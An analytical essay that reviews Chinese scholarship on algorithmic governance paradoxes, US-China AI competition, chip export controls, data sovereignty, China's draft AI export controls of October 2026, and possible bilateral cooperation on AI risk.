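In *算法治理逻辑预设中的悖论与范式变革* ("Paradoxes and Paradigm Shifts in the Logical Presuppositions of Algorithmic Governance"), Zhang Haizhu and Li Zhixin (2026) argue more generally that the dangers come from successful use of algorithms as well as misuse, because government by algorithm rests on assumptions that undermine each other. They describe four paradoxes.

Officials turn to big data for certain knowledge, but it leaves out whatever people can't quantify, and a correlation that holds across a population may be wrong about an individual. Accuracy also requires masses of data, which harms privacy, and in an unequal society an efficient system can make existing discrimination more efficient too. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If police software wrongly marks a quiet district as dangerous, more officers patrol it and make more arrests, and the arrests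 go back into the software as proof of the danger. Finally, people trust algorithms because they seem politically neutral, although any system that distributes benefits and penalties is political.

"Paradox" is too strong a word for some of the four. The conflict between privacy and accuracy is an ordinary trade-off, and a city can strike a different balance for ambulances than for benefit fraud. Zhang and Li claim that neural networks work precisely because nobody can explain them, but later recommend research on explainable machine-learning models. The self-fulfilling prophecy is the strongest of the four paradoxes, because the system destroys the evidence that would reveal its mistake.

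Que and Yan could reply that they share many of these concerns. They criticise the urge to eliminate uncertainty, and their conclusion accepts that using technology is a political choice full of value judgements. They could add that perceptual governance does not rely on old data, because it involves continuous sensing and correction. Zhang and Li concede that practice varies greatly with the setting, and that they offer a direction for reform, not a working plan.

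The reply that these systems correct themselves holds for traffic. If the City Brain misjudges a junction, the queue grows and the sensors record it, whatever the software predicted. The reply fails for policing, because the number of arrests depends on where the police look. Reading the public mood from social networks is more like policing. If officials respond to an angry neighbourhood by deleting its posts, the next reading will show a calmer neighbourhood, and the system will count the deletion as a success.

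Officials would need a measure that their own actions don't distort. Zhang and Li recommend that governments keep using "small data" (traditional samples) alongside big data, and keep looking for causes behind the correlations. An anonymous survey of a few hundred residents could show whether people are still angry after the posts have gone. Zhang and Li also want the people an algorithm affects to help decide where officials may use it. Liu Yongmou and Tan Taicheng (2023), in *数字治理的认知重构与行动导向*, likewise argue for a "limited" technical governance that restrains the habit of calculation. Zhang and Li admit that they have not worked out how ordinary people, many of whom don't know that algorithms are used to assess them, would take part.

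## US–China rivalry, data and international rules

In the conclusion of their 2025 article, Que and Yan turn from governing cities to relations between states. They write that the right to use technology peacefully faces serious challenges. In their view, politics and weapons-making hinder the right to cooperate, and unreasonable small-group arrangements and export control rules limit the right to take part in governing technology. They add that a digital divide weakens the right to share the benefits, because those who already have the most tend to gain the most.

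The passage names no country, but most Chinese readers would recognize the reference to the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on American AI policy, quotes a blunter version of the complaint from Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations. In a Security Council debate on AI, Zhang accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and building "exclusive small clubs". Que and Yan don't give an example of a club or a control, so readers have to look elsewhere to check whether their complaint is right.

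Que apparently wrote about American AI strategy with Zhang Jiteng in 2020, and about American policy tools with Yan and Wang Luyao in early 2022. Both works came before the United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022, and well before Donald Trump returned to office.

### American policy since 2025

Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025), of Tongji University in Shanghai, write in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition") that the Biden administration tried to stay ahead in AI while writing safety rules for it. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety and in January 2025 signed a new one to remove barriers to American leadership. Vice-President Vance told a Paris summit the next month that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Lu and Cai add that the White House budget office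 kept some risk-management rules for federal agencies, so policy changed less than the speeches suggested.

They also think the American goal changed from staying ahead to making the gap permanent, because a small lead no longer felt safe in Washington after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best Western ones. By their figure, the computing cost of training it was a twentieth of GPT-4's.

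Xiao Qian (2025), in *Behind America's New AI Policy*, sees more continuity between the two administrations, which both regarded AI as essential to national security and economic competitiveness and wanted the United States to keep its lead. In July 2025 Trump published an action plan, "Winning the Race", and signed three executive orders, on federal procurement, infrastructure and technology exports.

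The complaint about small clubs doesn't fit the order on exports, which aims to sell American AI to as many countries as possible. It applies better to the "Chip 4" grouping of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, through which, according to Lu and Cai, Washington tries to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China. A fairer objection to the new policy would be that buyers may come to depend on American suppliers for everything from chips to models and find it hard to switch.

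Washington tightened and loosened its export controls several times in 2025. In April it stopped sales to China of two chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, which the companies had designed to comply with earlier limits. It allowed the sales again in July, and by August the companies had agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. At the end of September the Commerce Department extended its entity list, which names organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence, to subsidiaries at least half owned by anyone on it. The list then had 3,163 entries. In November, after Trump met Xi, Washington suspended the extension for a year. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a much more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a 25 per cent share of the revenue.

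Lu and Cai, writing before those last two steps, describe American policy as a move from technical controls to a "full blockade". They treat the July decision as a tactical loosening that would take sales from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Later events do not fit well with a full blockade, but they do support Que and Yan's charge of politicisation, since a government that sells permission for a share of the revenue, or suspends a rule after a summit, is plainly bargaining. American officials could reply that the H20 was weak enough to sell safely and that Chinese dependence on American chips is good for security, though that argument is much harder to make for the H200.

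Some of Lu and Cai's dates are wrong. They credit the Trump administration with a "Buy American" rule of February 2024, when Biden was president. They also attribute to Trump a Justice Department rule on sensitive data that came out on 8 January 2025, twelve days before Biden left office. And they write, without a source, that the Commerce Department began requiring licences for cloud computing, advanced algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in March 2025. A Biden rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, and Trump's officials announced in May that they would scrap it. These errors all exaggerate the break between the two presidents. With the dates corrected, Xiao's account of rivalry with China is more convincing, and the real break is over domestic safety rules.

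*Mutually Assured Deregulation* links that break to the rivalry. It argues that American party leaders describe AI as a contest for national survival and then cut back any restraint that might slow it. Que and Yan worry about states using technology as a weapon against each other, but they don't address the risk that officials who believe they are in a race may drop protections for their own citizens. Officials outside the United States could be tempted to do the same.

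### From data sovereignty to a say in the rules

Data sovereignty is the claim that a state has authority over data produced or held in its territory. Writing in 2025, Que and Yan mention it only once, alongside privacy, as a question that arises when private companies gain power. Their first concern is therefore domestic, namely whether a company or a public authority controls the data.

The idea also supports the complaint about governance, because a state with authority over its data can object when a group of other states writes the rules for that data without consulting it. Que and Yan don't spell out this step, but other Chinese scholars do. Que had apparently written about global data security with Wang Ziyue in 2022 and about the official Chinese idea of a "community of common destiny" in cyberspace with Li Hong in 2019.

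Tang Zheng (2025), an international lawyer at Wuhan University, examines data sovereignty in *数据主权的博弈与理论重构* ("The Contest over Data Sovereignty and Its Theoretical Reconstruction"). Tang admits that the theory is immature and that many countries at first dismissed it as data protectionism. States use four different tests to decide who has authority over data: where the data is, where the effects fall, where someone acted and who controls the data.

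Suppose a Shanghai clinic keeps its patient records with an American cloud company on servers in Singapore, and a thief in Poland copies them. The first test points to Singapore, the second to China and the third to Poland. The fourth points to China if the clinic counts as the controller and to the United States if the cloud company does. Two of the usual remedies, keeping data in the country and restricting its export, also create conflict between governments. Tang would give authority to a state that has a reasonable connection with the data and accepts responsibility for protecting it. Tang expects this to strengthen China's claim to a say in global data rules and make it easier to agree on flexible ones.

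The responsibility is the best part of the proposal because it gives other countries something to hold China to. "Reasonable connection" is weaker because China and the United States would both have one in the clinic's case, and someone would still have to decide whose took priority.

Xu Wanxiu and Zuo Xiaodong (2025) are more confident that China already has an answer. In *全球竞争格局下的中国特色数据跨境流动治理方案研究* ("China's Approach to Cross-Border Data Flow Governance in the Context of Global Competition"), they derive the Chinese approach from the holistic national security concept and judge a data transfer by whether it is secure and trustworthy. They want China to offer this approach to the world, and their recommendations include international cooperation, better technology, training and publicity abroad. Publicity will probably help least, because a government in Brasília or Nairobi has no reason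 to adopt a Chinese security doctrine, however well China explains it. Such a government might still sign an agreement that let it keep its own doctrine.

In *人工智能时代的数据安全与国际治理合作框架探究*, an article on data security and international cooperation in the age of AI, Wei Yuanyuan (2025) combines the community of common destiny with "embedded liberalism". This is the political scientist John Ruggie's name for the trade system after 1945, in which countries opened their markets but kept room for their own social policies. Applied to data, this approach would let Brazil keep its privacy law and China keep its security reviews while both agreed on how data may travel between them. The approach would not help a company ordered by one government to hand over records that the other forbade it to release.

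The principle of data sovereignty also supports the American measures that Chinese scholars dislike. The Justice Department rule of January 2025 restricts Chinese access to bulk sensitive personal data about Americans, which Lu and Cai call a data blockade. China's reviews of data leaving the country rest on the same claim, that a government may keep sensitive data from a rival. Anyone who accepts this claim for China must also accept it for the United States, and can dispute only how far each country's restrictions go.

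### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" (ChinaTalk, October 2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

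Que and Yan published their complaint a year before this draft. They object to "unreasonable" controls and leave room for reasonable ones, so the draft does not make them hypocrites. But they never say how to tell the two apart, and Chinese scholars now need an answer as much as American scholars do, because Beijing has its own list.

A reasonable control would at least name the harm it prevents, exempt public knowledge and apply to every buyer who poses the same risk. The Chinese draft does well on the second point because it exempts published research and open models, which are also the main way Chinese AI reaches the rest of the world. Lu and Cai regard open models as China's best route around American controls, since code can be shared without shipping hardware. They count more than ten thousand models on the sharing platform Hugging Face that developers have built from Alibaba's Qwen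 series. The exemption therefore serves China's interests as well as everyone else's. The draft's reference to "misuse" is a start at naming the harm, but it is too broad to explain why one technology is on the list and another isn't. Whether the control treats buyers who pose the same risk alike will depend largely on how officials grant licences.

The draft's exemption for websites and apps works against data sovereignty, because it makes it easier for foreign users of a restricted Chinese model to send their data abroad than to keep it at home. If Malaysia's health ministry wanted to use such a model on patient records, it could do so online without a licence, presumably through servers in China. But the Chinese supplier would need permission to let the ministry run the model on its own servers, which would keep the records in Malaysia. An open model would solve the problem if one were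 good enough for the job.

China has also tried to answer the complaint about unequal benefits. Lu and Cai describe a Chinese plan at the United Nations to give developing countries open models and training, as well as proposals for an AI applications centre with the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and for a World AI Cooperation Organisation. They also cite a 2022 estimate by an American think tank that moving chip production home would raise costs by 35 to 65 per cent. Poorer countries would feel that most, and free models would help them somewhat. But the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation also has limited membership. If small groups are acceptable when they share technology, Que and Yan must object to what the American groups do rather than to their size.

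Small groups of countries have not replaced the United Nations. Qi Haotian points out that the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on helping countries build AI capacity that July. Neither is binding, but both governments evidently still want the approval of countries outside their own groups.

### Where the two countries could cooperate

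Lu and Cai see room for cooperation on AI safety, international standards and stopping the spread of intelligent weapons. They propose that the two countries keep competition in basic research within limits, study risks together, look for civilian uses in which their strengths complement each other, and concentrate on managing crises in military matters. These proposals are more practical than Que and Yan's general call to steer technology toward benefiting humanity, because an official could turn most of them into an agenda.

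Crisis management looks like the most urgent issue. Lu and Cai write that Beijing and Washington have no basic rules on red lines, establishing the cause of an accident, or warning each other. If an American drone misidentified a Chinese patrol and fired, Chinese commanders would have to guess whether someone had ordered the strike or the system had malfunctioned. Both militaries keep their systems secret, so each would probably assume a strike by the other was deliberate.

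Qi's theory explains why countries cooperate more easily in some of these fields than in others. It classifies risks by how serious they are and how easy they are to identify, and ease of identification matters more to whether countries cooperate. When a risk is serious and easy to identify, even rivals who distrust each other have reason to share information and prepare for emergencies. When it is minor and easy to identify, they can jointly develop things such as epidemic forecasts. Serious risks that are hard to identify, like those of AI in military command, push countries into a race because each fears what the other may be hiding. When a risk is minor and hard to identify, they keep a cautious distance.

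If Qi is right, countries will race in the cases where they most need to cooperate. Losing control of an AI system, for example, would be serious and hard to detect in advance. But Qi also says that relations can move between types as technology changes. Better tests would make a danger easier to identify and so give rivals a reason to manage it together. That is a strong argument for studying risks jointly, as Lu and Cai suggest, before attempting common standards. Standards depend on agreement about how serious the risks are, and Qi finds that China and Europe tend to rate data and ethical risks as high, while the United States rates them lower.

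In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue against borrowing the rest of the plan from nuclear arms control. They argue that classing AI and nuclear technology together as "disruptive" overlooks real differences in what they are and how they affect the world, and that likening today's rivalry to the Cold War oversimplifies it and ignores everyone except the two great powers.

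Both points seem right. Inspectors can count warheads, but a trained model can be copied onto a drive, and the same model may help both a hospital and a hacker. Lu and Cai themselves mention the European Union's AI law, India's subsidised computing and the Gulf states' data centres, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would bind none of them. Still, parts of the nuclear experience apply to AI. A hotline, for example, lets leaders talk before they act, whichever weapon is involved.

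The objection also applies to Que and Yan's "right to use technology peacefully", which has a precedent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognises every member's right to civilian nuclear energy, and in return the members without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and to accept inspections. Que and Yan claim the right but don't mention any obligations that would come with it. Adding obligations would be difficult, since nobody yet knows how to inspect a country's AI as thoroughly as its uranium. Without them, though, an American official has little reason to believe that a chip sold for peaceful use will only be used that way.

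Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Tsinghua centre CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). This is a second attempt. Qi records that Xi and Biden agreed on such a dialogue in November 2023 and that officials held the first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. A channel for reporting AI accidents would be a sensible first subject, because neither side would have to lift any export controls to set it up. Other countries could join it later, which would partly address Que and Yan's complaint about who gets a say.
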